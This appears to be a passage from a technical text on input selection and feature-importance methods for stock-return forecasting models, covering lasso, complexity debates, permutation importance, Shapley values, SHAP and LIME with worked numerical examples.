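An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation method. In a linear model, for example, a weight of 0.033 on momentum raises a stock's forecast by 0.066 standard deviations if its momentum is two standard deviations above average. If the stock's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10%, that is 0.66 percentage points.

Shallow decision trees are also readable. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions, such as whether turnover is above 5%, sorts stocks into at most eight groups, each with its own forecast. At each step, the fitting algorithm picks the question that most reduces the error, so the tree selects inputs as it grows. The tree's choice between M1 and M2 is as arbitrary as the lasso's. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can look at the curves one by one.

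Buch and colleagues note that parsimony is only one part of interpretability. A model with five inputs is still hard to understand if one of them is a score that a vendor calculates by a secret method. Lasso weights also need careful interpretation, because the penalty shrinks them and each weight depends on which other inputs are in the model.

### Selecting whole curves

Freyberger, Neuhierl and Weber (2020), in *Dissecting Characteristics Nonparametrically*, fitted an additive model to US stock returns to find out which company characteristics add information once the others are in the model. They approximated each curve with splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly, so a single characteristic $j$ has several coefficients $\beta_{jk}$. An ordinary lasso might delete one piece of momentum's curve and leave the rest. The adaptive group lasso uses the penalty

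$$\lambda \sum_j w_j \sqrt{\sum_k \beta_{jk}^2}$$

which keeps or removes the whole curve. The procedure runs twice. In the first run every characteristic has the same $w_j$. In the second, $w_j$ is larger for characteristics whose first-run coefficients were small, and any that the first run removed stay out.

*Freyberger, Neuhierl & Weber (2020)*, Matsumae's (2026) study notes on that paper, describes a sample of 36 characteristics for about 5,000 stocks from 1963 to 2015. About 15 characteristics survived selection, but only 7 did among stocks above the 20% size cutoff on the New York Stock Exchange. These counts are second-hand and may differ between versions of the paper. The paper's published abstract confirms the general result that many known predictors add nothing to the others and that nonlinear relationships matter.

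The drop from 15 to 7 should interest a large fund, which can barely trade the smallest companies. The method may have selected some inputs mainly because of stocks the fund will never buy. The effect of a characteristic could also depend on the company's size, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent. Dong and Li, in *Specification Lasso and an Application in Financial Markets*, extend the method to allow such interactions, although the reader then has to interpret surfaces as well as curves.

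### Testing one new factor against the old ones

Researchers have published hundreds of factors. A factor here is the return on a portfolio, typically one that buys stocks with a high value of some characteristic and sells short those with a low value. Feng, Giglio and Xiu (2020), in *Taming the Factor Zoo*, asked whether a newly proposed factor helps explain average returns beyond all the existing ones. One version of their data had 99 monthly factors from July 1980 to December 2016, and 1,825 portfolios of stocks sorted by the underlying characteristics.

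A useless new factor can appear to matter if a researcher lets the lasso choose which existing factors to control for, then adds the new one and tests its coefficient. This can happen when the lasso drops an existing factor that matters. Suppose an old factor has a true weight of 0.05 and the lasso, with a penalty of 0.06, drops it. If the new factor has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.8 with the old one, the regression will give it a weight of about 0.04, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that it matters.

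Feng and colleagues therefore select controls twice:

1. A first lasso finds the existing factors that help explain the portfolios' average returns. It uses each portfolio's covariance with each factor, a measure of how closely the two move together.
2. A second lasso finds the existing factors whose covariances with the portfolios best predict the new factor's covariances. This would catch the old factor in the example, because it closely resembles the new one.
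3. An ordinary regression includes the new factor and every control chosen in either step, and the researchers test the new factor's coefficient.

Most of the recent factors tested turned out to be redundant, but a few, including profitability, had statistically significant explanatory power beyond that of the hundreds already proposed. The estimates for the new factors were stable, although the model chosen by a simple lasso was not. A firm could therefore defend profitability with more confidence than the list of controls. But the test concerns average returns across portfolios, so a factor that passes it may still do little to improve forecasts of next month's returns.

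### Whether a few characteristics are enough

Despite the finding that most new factors are redundant, Kozak, Nagel and Santosh showed in *Shrinking the Cross Section* that a few characteristics could not adequately summarise expected stock returns, although a fairly small number of principal components could. They estimated a stochastic discount factor, a weighted combination of factors that accounts for average returns across stocks. Its weights are proportional to those of the portfolio with the highest attainable Sharpe ratio.

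A principal component is a weighted mixture of all the factors, chosen to capture as much of their joint movement as possible. The method shrinks the contribution of low-variance components, on the argument that very steady returns would attract competing investors. A model with five components may therefore be compact, but each component can depend on every characteristic. An analyst who describes the first component as "mostly momentum" would still need all the original data to calculate it.

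Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, tested whether data in macroeconomics, microeconomics and finance favour models with few inputs. Their statistical model estimated from the data both how likely each input was to have a nonzero weight and how strongly to shrink the weights. The lasso can return only one list of inputs for each penalty, whereas their method usually spread probability over a wide set of models, many of them with a large number of inputs. In an earlier version of the paper, a clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only when the researchers strongly favoured very small models in advance.

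Their subtitle calls sparsity an illusion, but the result partly reflects uncertainty about which inputs matter. If only momentum mattered and the data could not distinguish M1 from M2, probability would be split between two models even though one input would be enough. A wide spread of plausible models therefore does not prove that the market depends on many inputs, any more than a short lasso list proves that it depends on few.

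Kozak and colleagues' result can also be reconciled with Freyberger and colleagues', because a characteristic may add too little to pass a selection test and still improve a portfolio that combines dozens of such small contributions.

### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, made the strongest case against short models. They proved, under their assumptions, that simple models understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations can do better. They tested this by forecasting the US market's monthly return from 1926 to 2020 using 15 inputs, including valuation ratios, interest rates and the previous month's return. They turned these into up to 12,000 random Fourier features, each a sine or cosine of a randomly weighted mixture of the inputs, and fitted the model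 to only the 12 months of data before each forecast.

With 12 features and 12 months of data, one set of weights fits the past exactly, and those weights tend to be extreme. With 12,000 features, countless sets fit exactly. "Ridgeless" regression, the limit of ridge as the penalty approaches zero, chooses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which makes the forecasts less volatile. In the slide presentation *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) reports an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 for the complex market-timing strategy. He advises computing as many features as possible and including "all plausibly relevant predictors", but says this does not justify adding arbitrary ones.

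Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that this model learned almost nothing from its inputs. Whenever a ridgeless regression has more features than months, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the window:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_{k,t}\, r_{t-k+1}$$

The weight $w_{k,t}$ depends on how similar today's inputs are to the inputs just before that past return. With thousands of random features, similarity is approximately $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two sets of inputs. Similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at 1. Valuation ratios and interest rates change slowly, so the latest month is usually the most similar, and the model gives recent returns the most weight. When the inputs are volatile, distances grow and all the weights shrink. The model therefore behaves like a momentum strategy that takes smaller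 positions in volatile periods.

Nagel wrote that strategy down directly. It weights the past 12 returns in the proportions 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 1, then divides by the average variance of the 15 inputs. He compared the strategies by information ratio, which here is the average return left after adjusting for market exposure, divided by the volatility of that remaining return.

| Strategy | Information ratio | t-statistic |
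|---|---|---|
| 12,000 random features | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Similarity formula applied to the 15 inputs | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| Volatility-timed momentum rule | 0.39 | 3.7 |

After he also allowed for the momentum rule, the information ratio of the 12,000-feature strategy fell to 0.10, with a t-statistic of 0.9.

Nagel ran two further tests of whether the model had learned from the data or had succeeded by coincidence. In the first, he added an artificial component to market returns that made them reverse, so that a momentum strategy would lose money. The model still put positive weights on recent returns, and its abnormal returns turned negative. In the second, he scrambled the inputs to remove most of their predictive content while preserving their persistence and changes in volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before. An analyst who attributed the model's forecasts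 to a high dividend-price ratio would therefore be wrong, because the inputs served mostly to show how recent each month was and how volatile the period had been.

Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the recent challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. Some of their answers are persuasive. Buncic, another critic, found that the advantage of complexity disappeared when he averaged forecasts across random draws before measuring performance. Kelly and Malamud respond that averaging many simple models produces a complex one. Buncic also objected that the regression had no intercept. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), a set of Korean seminar slides on the debate, they answer that they left it out to stop the model from learning the well-known momentum effect. If Nagel is right, the model still produced a momentum strategy.

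The general theory could be correct even if this market-timing strategy is a poor example of it. For the 12-month strategy, Nagel's reversal test is hard to dispute, because a model that had learned from the data should have changed its weights when the data changed. He found the same mechanism with windows of 60 and 120 months. He accepts that such a model could learn real relationships from much longer samples, and that forecasting thousands of stocks together might require fewer years of data.

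*Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) also qualifies the advice to use as many features and as little penalty as possible. Laguerre derives a minimum penalty below which ridge regression on random features cannot beat a forecast of zero, however strong the signal. If the relationship between inputs and returns drifts, the model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. When the signal weakens after fitting, the resulting distortion grows with the number of features. In his market forecasts, portfolios built with an estimated minimum penalty did better than a simple reversal strategy, so he does not reject complex models altogether.

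### What a short, readable model costs

The case for large models is stronger when they compare thousands of stocks. *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* (Didisheim, Ke and colleagues, 2023) found that models with more factors than training observations beat simpler ones by a large margin. Those models were dense, meaning that they gave every factor some weight. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (Afsharhajari and Li, 2026) compared a dense portfolio with a sparse alternative, using up to 432 million nonlinear factors generated from 130 company characteristics. The dense portfolio used ridgeless regression, while the sparse one used basis pursuit, which fits the training data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute weights and needs at most 180 factors for a 180-month window.

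The sparse portfolio did worse with smaller sets of candidates, including at the largest scale Didisheim and colleagues had examined. With 432 million candidates, its annual Sharpe ratio over 1993–2022 was higher, at about 3.59 against 3.53. The difference is small, but it suggests that dropping nearly all the factors need not reduce performance if there are enough candidates to choose from.

The result offers little to someone who wants a readable model. Each of the 180 factors mixes all 130 characteristics, and the sparse portfolio's sensitivity was spread more evenly over those characteristics than the dense portfolio's. The most important characteristic accounted for 1.15% of total sensitivity in the sparse portfolio and 2.17% in the dense one. If all the characteristics had counted equally, each would have accounted for 0.77%. A firm that told investors its model used "only 180 factors"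 would be accurate, but investors would think the model was much simpler than it is.

Barendse and Cheng's test gives a rough estimate of how much performance a model loses when its list of inputs is short enough to read. Replacing an elastic net on hundreds of inputs with a regression on three lowered the R-squared by a third and the Sharpe ratio by more than half, a bigger loss than replacing the best neural network with the elastic net. This result is a poor guide to an additive model with 15 well-chosen curves, which might recover much of the loss. A firm can measure its own loss by putting the short model and the large one through the same walk-forward test, with the same trading costs and only the stocks it can trade.

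## Importance measured by shuffling or removing an input

A firm that keeps its large model can still find out which inputs the model depends on by shuffling an input's values, fixing them at a constant or deleting the input, then measuring how much worse the forecasts become. Fitting a model built from decision trees also produces an importance score for each input, which is popular because it takes almost no extra computation.

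### Impurity importance

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees. The fitting program grows each tree on a random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split. When the target is a return, impurity is the variance of returns within a group of observations, and every split lowers it a little. An input's impurity importance in one tree is the total reduction from all the splits that use it:

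$$I_j = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{splits on } j} \frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta_t$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the fall in variance at split $t$, and $n_t/n$ is the share of observations that reach it. The forest's score is the average over its trees.

This score favours inputs with many possible split points, as *Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* explains. A yes-or-no input, such as whether a company pays a dividend, allows only one split. Turnover may allow thousands, and the best of those will often fit noise in the sample. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, simulated 120 observations of a yes-or-no outcome with five useless inputs. One was continuous and the others had between two and twenty categories. Over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories.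 The bias is probably worse in forecasting returns, because the data contain so little signal. An industry label with dozens of values could rank first for this reason alone.

*The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) presents a correction that removes this bias and is almost as fast to compute as the original score. Another problem is that the usual score is calculated from the data used to fit the trees. It can therefore rate inputs as important even when they do not predict unseen data, according to *Permutation feature importance* in the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

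### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance, also called mean decrease accuracy or MDA, for random forests in 2001. It works with any model:

1. Fit the model and record its error on data that it has not seen.
2. Shuffle one input's values among those observations and leave everything else in place.
3. Forecast again with the same fitted model and record the new error.
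4. Repeat with different shuffles and average the increase in error.

With squared error, $n$ observations and $K$ shuffles, the score for input $j$ is

$$PI_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i^{(j,k)})\big)^2 - \big(r_i - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\hat f$ is the fitted model, $x_i$ is the original set of inputs and $x_i^{(j,k)}$ is the same set with input $j$ taken from shuffle $k$.

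The data must be unseen because a model that has memorised chance patterns in a useless input will forecast its training data worse when that input is shuffled. Random forests already have unseen data for each tree, the "out-of-bag" observations left out of its sample. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, explain that using them avoids inflated scores for inputs that contribute nothing. Out-of-bag observations give less protection in a panel of stocks, because stocks move together and a tree's sample usually includes many other stocks from the same month as the one left out. A later walk-forward window is therefore safer.

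Analysts who use the scores to select inputs should compute them on the validation window. Man and Chan (2020), in *The best way to select features?*, did this for most of their datasets, using 60% of the data for fitting, 20% for selection and 20% for testing.

In a panel, analysts must also decide whether to shuffle an input across the whole window or only within each month. If the fund ranks stocks each month, shuffling within each month better matches that decision. But it has no effect on a macroeconomic series such as inflation, because every stock has the same value in a given month.

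A permutation score describes one fitted model. The scikit-learn manual notes that an input with a low score in a poor model could be very important in a better one, so analysts should check the model's accuracy on unseen data before computing scores. Ranking the inputs of Barendse and Cheng's five-layer network would be of little use because its Sharpe ratio was about zero.

### The substitution effect

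Suppose the fund with two identical momentum inputs, M1 and M2, and a valuation ratio, V, uses a linear model that splits the momentum weight evenly between M1 and M2. The table shows how many percentage points of R-squared the model loses when the fund disturbs it in each of three ways, ignoring estimation error.

| Disturbance | M1 | M2 | V | M1 and M2 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, same model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
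| Set to its average, same model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Drop and refit | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Shuffling V increases the model's error twice as much as dropping it. When V is shuffled, the model loses the information in V and also acts on wrong values, which adds an error of the same size. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that, for linear regression in general, the expected shuffling score is twice the squared weight times the input's variance.

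Dropping either momentum input and refitting leaves the R-squared unchanged, because the model shifts the weight to the other copy. An analyst who discards every input with a zero score would therefore discard both and keep only V. The R-squared would fall from 0.7% to 0.3%, and the fund would lose its strongest signal. Backward elimination avoids this because, once M2 is gone, dropping M1 lowers the R-squared by 0.4 percentage points.

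This distortion is called the substitution effect. Shuffling reduces it here but does not remove it, and each momentum input still ranks below V. The distortion grows quickly with the number of copies. Ten identical momentum inputs would each have a tenth of the weight and therefore a shuffle score of only 0.008 points.

Inputs with scores that small can easily fail a practical selection rule. *Feature selection by Marcos Lopez de Prado*, a post on the forum of the hedge fund Numerai, describes a rule that shuffles each input five times on each of five consecutive blocks of data. An input fails in a block if any shuffle improves the correlation between forecasts and the target. With ten copies of momentum, shuffles that improve the correlation by chance could eliminate all ten. The post suggests keeping any input that passes in at least one block, which lowers this risk.

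Redundant inputs can also rank too high. Man and Chan created artificial data with ten informative inputs, ten redundant inputs made by combining the informative ones, and twenty inputs of noise. In the regression test, permutation importance ranked a redundant input first in all 100 runs. That input summarized several informative ones well, so the ranking was useful for prediction but misleading about where the information came from.

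### Scoring clusters of inputs

Marcos López de Prado, a quantitative investor whose books popularised these scores in finance, proposed scoring similar inputs together to make the method robust to substitution effects (*Machine Learning for Asset Managers*, 2020). Analysts first group inputs by a measure of distance, usually based on correlation, so that inputs with similar histories fall in the same cluster. They then shuffle all the inputs in a cluster at once and measure the loss. In the example, the momentum cluster scores 0.8 points and V scores 0.6, which is the right order. The program must apply the same shuffle to M1 and M2, because shuffling them separately lowers the momentum score to 0.6, level with V.

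The method assumes that each input belongs to one cluster and that clusters share no important information. A stock's turnover, for example, may be related to both momentum and company size. The software documentation *Feature Clusters* describes replacing such an input with the part that a regression on the other clusters cannot explain. However, "turnover after removing what momentum and size explain" is harder to describe to a client than turnover. The replacement is unnecessary if the clusters are clearly separated according to silhouette scores, which compare an input's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the next nearest.

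Clustering also needs reliable correlations. An article on the trading platform MQL5 recommends cleaning the correlation matrix first. "Denoising" reduces the patterns that random data would produce, and "detoning" removes the movement common to all inputs. Without these steps, the clusters may partly reflect chance.

Chan (2021), whose company sells software for the method, reports a test on monthly S&P 500 returns. Selecting inputs by cluster gave an accuracy of 58.3%, compared with 51.7% for ordinary permutation importance and 33.3% for a model with every input. These figures would match 35, 31 and 20 correct forecasts in a test of 60 months. If the test was that short, selecting by cluster produced only four more correct forecasts than ordinary permutation importance, which could easily be luck.

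The clusters in that test were also more mixed than their names implied. Chan called one "Fundamental" and the other "Technical", but the fundamental cluster included the Treasury bill rate and inflation along with valuation ratios, and the technical cluster included the ratio of dividends to earnings. An algorithm can establish that these series moved together, but an analyst names the clusters, and a neat name may make a mixed cluster look like a single economic idea.

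### Scoring each input alone

Another way to avoid substitution is to fit a separate model on each input. The software guide *feature_diagnostics* calls this single feature importance. M1 and M2 would each score 0.4 points and V would score 0.3, so neither momentum input would score lower because the other duplicates it. Like a filter that scores inputs one at a time, the method assumes that an input's value does not depend on the others, and it does not show that M1 and M2 are duplicates.

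A version that takes less computation keeps the trained model and sets all the inputs except one to zero. *Explainable Clustering and Application to Wealth Management Compliance* (2019) uses such a method, called SFIT, and compares the resulting loss with the loss when every input is zero. The paper presents SFIT as robust to correlation among inputs. But in the momentum example, the trained model has only half the momentum weight on M1. With squared error, M1 alone would score 0.3 points, the same as V, even though a model refitted on M1 would do better. The score is fair only if the trained weights still make sense when the other inputs are missing.

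### Shuffling can create impossible companies

Hooker and Mentch object to shuffling for a different reason, in a paper they later revised with Siyu Zhou. When two inputs are strongly related, shuffling one produces combinations that never occur. A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Shuffling prices might give a company worth $50 million a share price of $5,000, as if it had only 10,000 shares. The training data contains no companies like this, so the model's forecast depends on how it extrapolates. The importance score then includes errors the model would never make in use.

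They showed the effect with a random forest fitted to 200 observations of two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, only one of which influenced the outcome. The forest learned the true relationship fairly well where there were data, but its forecasts in the empty regions depended on both inputs. Shuffling moved many observations into those regions, which made the irrelevant input look important. Neural networks had a related problem, because their forecasts in the empty regions varied widely from one fit to the next.

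A larger simulation had 2,000 observations and ten inputs, two of which were correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked this pair above three other inputs with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. Linear regression ranked the inputs correctly. The objection therefore applies to flexible models with related inputs, and a fund with a linear model has to worry only about substitution. The inputs in this simulation explained nearly all the variation in the outcome, so it is hard to know how large the distortion would be in a return model that explains less than 1%.

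Related inputs can score too high, as Hooker and Mentch complain, or too low, because of the substitution effect, depending on the standard of comparison. M1's shuffle score of 0.2 is too high compared with the zero loss from dropping M1, and too low compared with the 0.8 for momentum as a whole. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* also warns of errors in both directions. According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), whether higher scores for correlated inputs count as a bias depends on the application. In genetics, they may help researchers find the region that contains the relevant variant.

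### Conditional shuffling

One alternative is to shuffle an input only among similar observations. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) defines similarity using the forest's own splits. To score share price, the program finds the other inputs related to it, such as market value. For each tree, it groups the observations using every cut-off the tree applies to those inputs. It then shuffles prices within each group, so a small company can receive only another small company's price.

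One test of conditional shuffling used twelve inputs, four of which had correlations of 0.9 with one another. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated inputs. Conditional shuffling gave almost equal scores to correlated and uncorrelated inputs with equally strong effects, but still somewhat overstated the importance of a correlated input that had no effect. The method shuffles values within groups of observations, and assumes that these groups are narrow enough to preserve the relationship between inputs and contain enough observations to shuffle.

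Shuffling within groups does not solve the M1 and M2 problem. If the program groups stocks by M2, the stocks in a narrow group all have nearly the same M1, so shuffling M1 changes almost nothing. M1's score falls towards zero, and so does M2's. An analyst who discards inputs with low scores could again drop momentum from the model entirely.

Debeer and Strobl distinguish marginal importance, an input's value without regard to the others, from partial importance, its value on top of the others. In their version of conditional shuffling, the analyst sets how closely related another input must be to the shuffled one before the program groups by it. Grouping by fewer inputs moves the score towards marginal importance. A fund buying its first momentum data should use marginal importance to compare M1 and M2 on their own, while a fund that already pays for M1 should use partial importance to see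 what M2 would add.

### Refitting the model

Hooker and Mentch also recommend methods that fit a new model. Analysts can refit without the input, or shuffle it before refitting so that the new model learns to ignore it. Either way, they evaluate both models on realistic observations. They can also replace the input with simulated values that keep its relationship to the other inputs, although the true relationship is rarely known outside a simulation. In Hooker and Mentch's tests, these methods and conditional shuffling ranked the inputs in the same order of importance, apart from random variation.

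The choice of method can change how inputs rank on real data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when the model was refitted after shuffling, probably because related inputs, such as the season, took its place. All these methods lower the scores of related inputs, so Hooker and Mentch advise removing or shuffling related pairs together and refitting the model.

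Refitting takes a lot of computation. In Barendse and Cheng's design, which refits yearly, scoring all 846 main inputs once would take almost 30,000 extra fits, compared with about 1,000 for scoring thirty clusters.

A loss of accuracy after dropping an input also does not prove that the input is related to returns. Mentch and Zhou, in *Getting Better from Worse* (2020), found that adding columns of random numbers can make a forest more accurate. A useless input may therefore improve forecasts just by adding a column, and removing it would make them worse. Shuffling the input before refitting is a better comparison because it keeps the number of columns the same. But some of their noise columns were correlated with a real input, and an ordinary shuffle destroys that correlation. The fair comparison for such an input is a random replacement with the same correlations.

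## Shapley values and local approximations

The Shapley value measures an input's contribution by comparing a model with and without that input for every combination of the other inputs, then averaging the differences. Methods that shuffle or remove an input compare the full model with only one altered version. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1951 as a fair way to divide a joint profit among the partners who earned it. In a forecasting model, the inputs take the place of the partners, and analysts must choose the payoff to divide. It can be the accuracy of all the forecasts or the size of one forecast, and this choice can change how the inputs rank.

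### The formula and its axioms

Let $D$ be the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ the payoff from using only the inputs in a subset $S$, which contains $|S|$ inputs. The Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is what $j$ adds to the payoff of the subset $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. Equivalently, one can add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, record how much adding $j$ changes the payoff, and average the results.

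Statisticians have used R-squared as the payoff in linear regression since at least 1987, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). The fund's two identical momentum inputs, M1 and M2, and its valuation ratio, V, can be added in six orders. The table gives the percentage points of R-squared that each input adds.

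| Orders | M1 adds | M2 adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three with M1 before M2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Three with M2 before M1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Keeping only the top input selects V, which gives an R-squared of 0.3%, although either momentum input alone would give 0.4%. Keeping the top two does no harm, because it selects V and one copy of momentum. The loss therefore depends on the cut-off and the number of copies. With ten copies of momentum, each would score 0.04 points, and several weak inputs could rank above all of them.

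Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the total payoff, here 0.7 points.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every combination get the same value.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any combination gets zero.
- Additivity: if the payoff is the sum of two others, such as the payoffs on two sets of data, each input's value is the sum of its values in the two.

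In the example, symmetry and efficiency force the even split between M1 and M2. The dummy axiom does not set the second copy's value to zero, because M2 adds 0.4 points whenever M1 is absent.

### SHAP for one forecast

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies the formula to a single forecast. The payoff $v(S)$ is the forecast to expect from the model given only this stock's values for the inputs in $S$. With no inputs, that is the model's average forecast, $\phi_0$. With all of them, it is the actual forecast, so

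$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j$$

In a linear model with independent inputs, $\phi_j$ is input $j$'s weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Suppose the average forecast is 1.0% a month, one standard deviation of momentum adds 0.6 percentage points, and one standard deviation of V adds 0.5. A stock with momentum two standard deviations above average and V one below gets +1.2 from momentum and −0.5 from V, for a forecast of 1.7%.

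Lundberg and Lee recast the axioms as three properties. The contributions add up to the forecast, a missing input gets a value of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's value does not fall. They showed that only Shapley values have all three properties, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves the result in more detail. The third property, consistency, was the main argument for using SHAP with decision trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) argued that existing attribution methods for trees were not consistent, so a change that made a model depend more on an input could lower that input's score.

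To rank inputs across a whole dataset, analysts average the absolute values over $n$ forecasts:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j^{(i)}\big|$$

Without the absolute values, positive and negative contributions would largely cancel. But with them, the score no longer shows whether high momentum raises or lowers forecasts. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) describe the usual selection procedure, which ranks inputs by this average and keeps those above a user-set threshold. They note that such procedures generally lack formal statistical guarantees. Many market studies use the ranking only as an explanation. In *Beyond Polarity*, for example, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to see which news-sentiment inputs mattered most in forecasts of whether oil futures would rise the following week.

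### Permutation, kernel and tree versions

An exact calculation needs the payoff of every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. The permutation version instead samples random orders of the inputs. For each order, it starts from another stock's values in the training data, switches the inputs one at a time to the values of the stock in question, and records how the forecast changes at each step. The average change for each input, over many orders and starting stocks, approximates its Shapley value.

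Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together in one regression. Each sampled subset becomes a row of ones and zeros showing which inputs are present, and the regression predicts the payoff from that row. A subset of size $|S|$ gets the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With 20 inputs, a subset of one has a weight of 0.05 and a subset of ten about 0.000001. The empty and full subsets have infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up exactly to the forecast. Lundberg and Lee found that this version needed fewer model runs than the permutation version for similar accuracy.

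TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees and needs no random sampling. When a tree splits on a known input, the algorithm follows the branch the stock would take. When the input is absent, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training observations that went each way. If 60% went to a branch that forecasts 0.5% and the rest to one that forecasts 1.5%, the expected forecast is 0.9%.

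### LIME's weighted local fit

LIME approximates a complex model near one case with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Make many altered versions of the case by randomly switching off some of its components, which could be single inputs or groups such as momentum.
2. Run the complex model on each version.
3. Give each version a weight according to its closeness to the original.
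4. Use the lasso to choose at most $K$ components, then estimate their weights by least squares.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the original case, $z$ is an altered version, $z'$ is the list of components switched on in it, $f$ is the complex model and $g$ is the simple one. $D$ measures distance, and the analyst chooses the width $\sigma$. A version at distance $\sigma$ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. A small $\sigma$ leaves few versions that count, while a large one mixes in regions where the model may behave differently. The explanation therefore depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with the model.

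Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME, but with Shapley weights and no limit on the number of components. With LIME's weights, the contributions don't necessarily add up to the forecast. LIME also uses the lasso, which chooses arbitrarily between nearly identical features, so it may list M1 for one stock and M2 for the next.

SHAP and a local slope can also differ, because SHAP explains why a forecast is above or below average, while the slope describes the effect of a small change in an input. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. At $x = 1$ the Shapley value is +2. The forecast is at its peak there, so a straight line fitted to points very close to $x = 1$ would have a slope of about zero, and a higher $x$ would not raise the forecast further, even though the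 Shapley value is positive.

Local explanations can help analysts choose inputs by exposing bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. In another experiment, non-experts used LIME's explanations to improve such a classifier. But an input missing from a few explanations may still matter for other cases, because LIME describes the model only near the cases it explains.

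### What an absent input means

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill the gap, and there are two ways to do so. The interventional version draws the absent values from the training data without regard to the known ones:

$$v(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the stock's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the randomly drawn values of the absent inputs. The conditional version, also called observational, draws only values that fit with what is known:

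$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The two agree if the inputs are independent. Market inputs seldom are, partly because the share price enters momentum, market value and most valuation ratios. Suppose the fitted model puts all its momentum weight on M1 and ignores M2. For the stock with the 1.7% forecast, the contributions in percentage points are:

| Input | Interventional | Conditional |
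|---|---|---|
| M1 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| M2 | 0 | +0.6 |
| V | −0.5 | −0.5 |

M2 gets credit in the conditional version because M1's value can be inferred from M2's. If the correlation between M1 and M2 were 0.5 instead of 1, and both were still two standard deviations above average, M2 would get +0.3 and M1 would get +0.9.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. The interventional version runs the model on companies that could not exist, the same fault that Hooker and Mentch found in shuffling. Slack and colleagues showed that this fault can be exploited. They built models that discriminated illegally on real cases but not on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. The conditional version avoids unrealistic cases, but it needs a second model to estimate how the inputs are related, and errors in that model affect the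 explanation.

The conditional version also gives different values when someone adds a copy of an input. Suppose a forecast rises by 0.6 points only when the model has both momentum and valuation (V). With one momentum input, momentum and V get 0.3 each. If momentum is entered twice, as M1 and M2, V gets 0.4 and each momentum input gets 0.1, so momentum's total falls to 0.2. A firm could therefore change the apparent importance of valuation by duplicating momentum, without changing any forecast.

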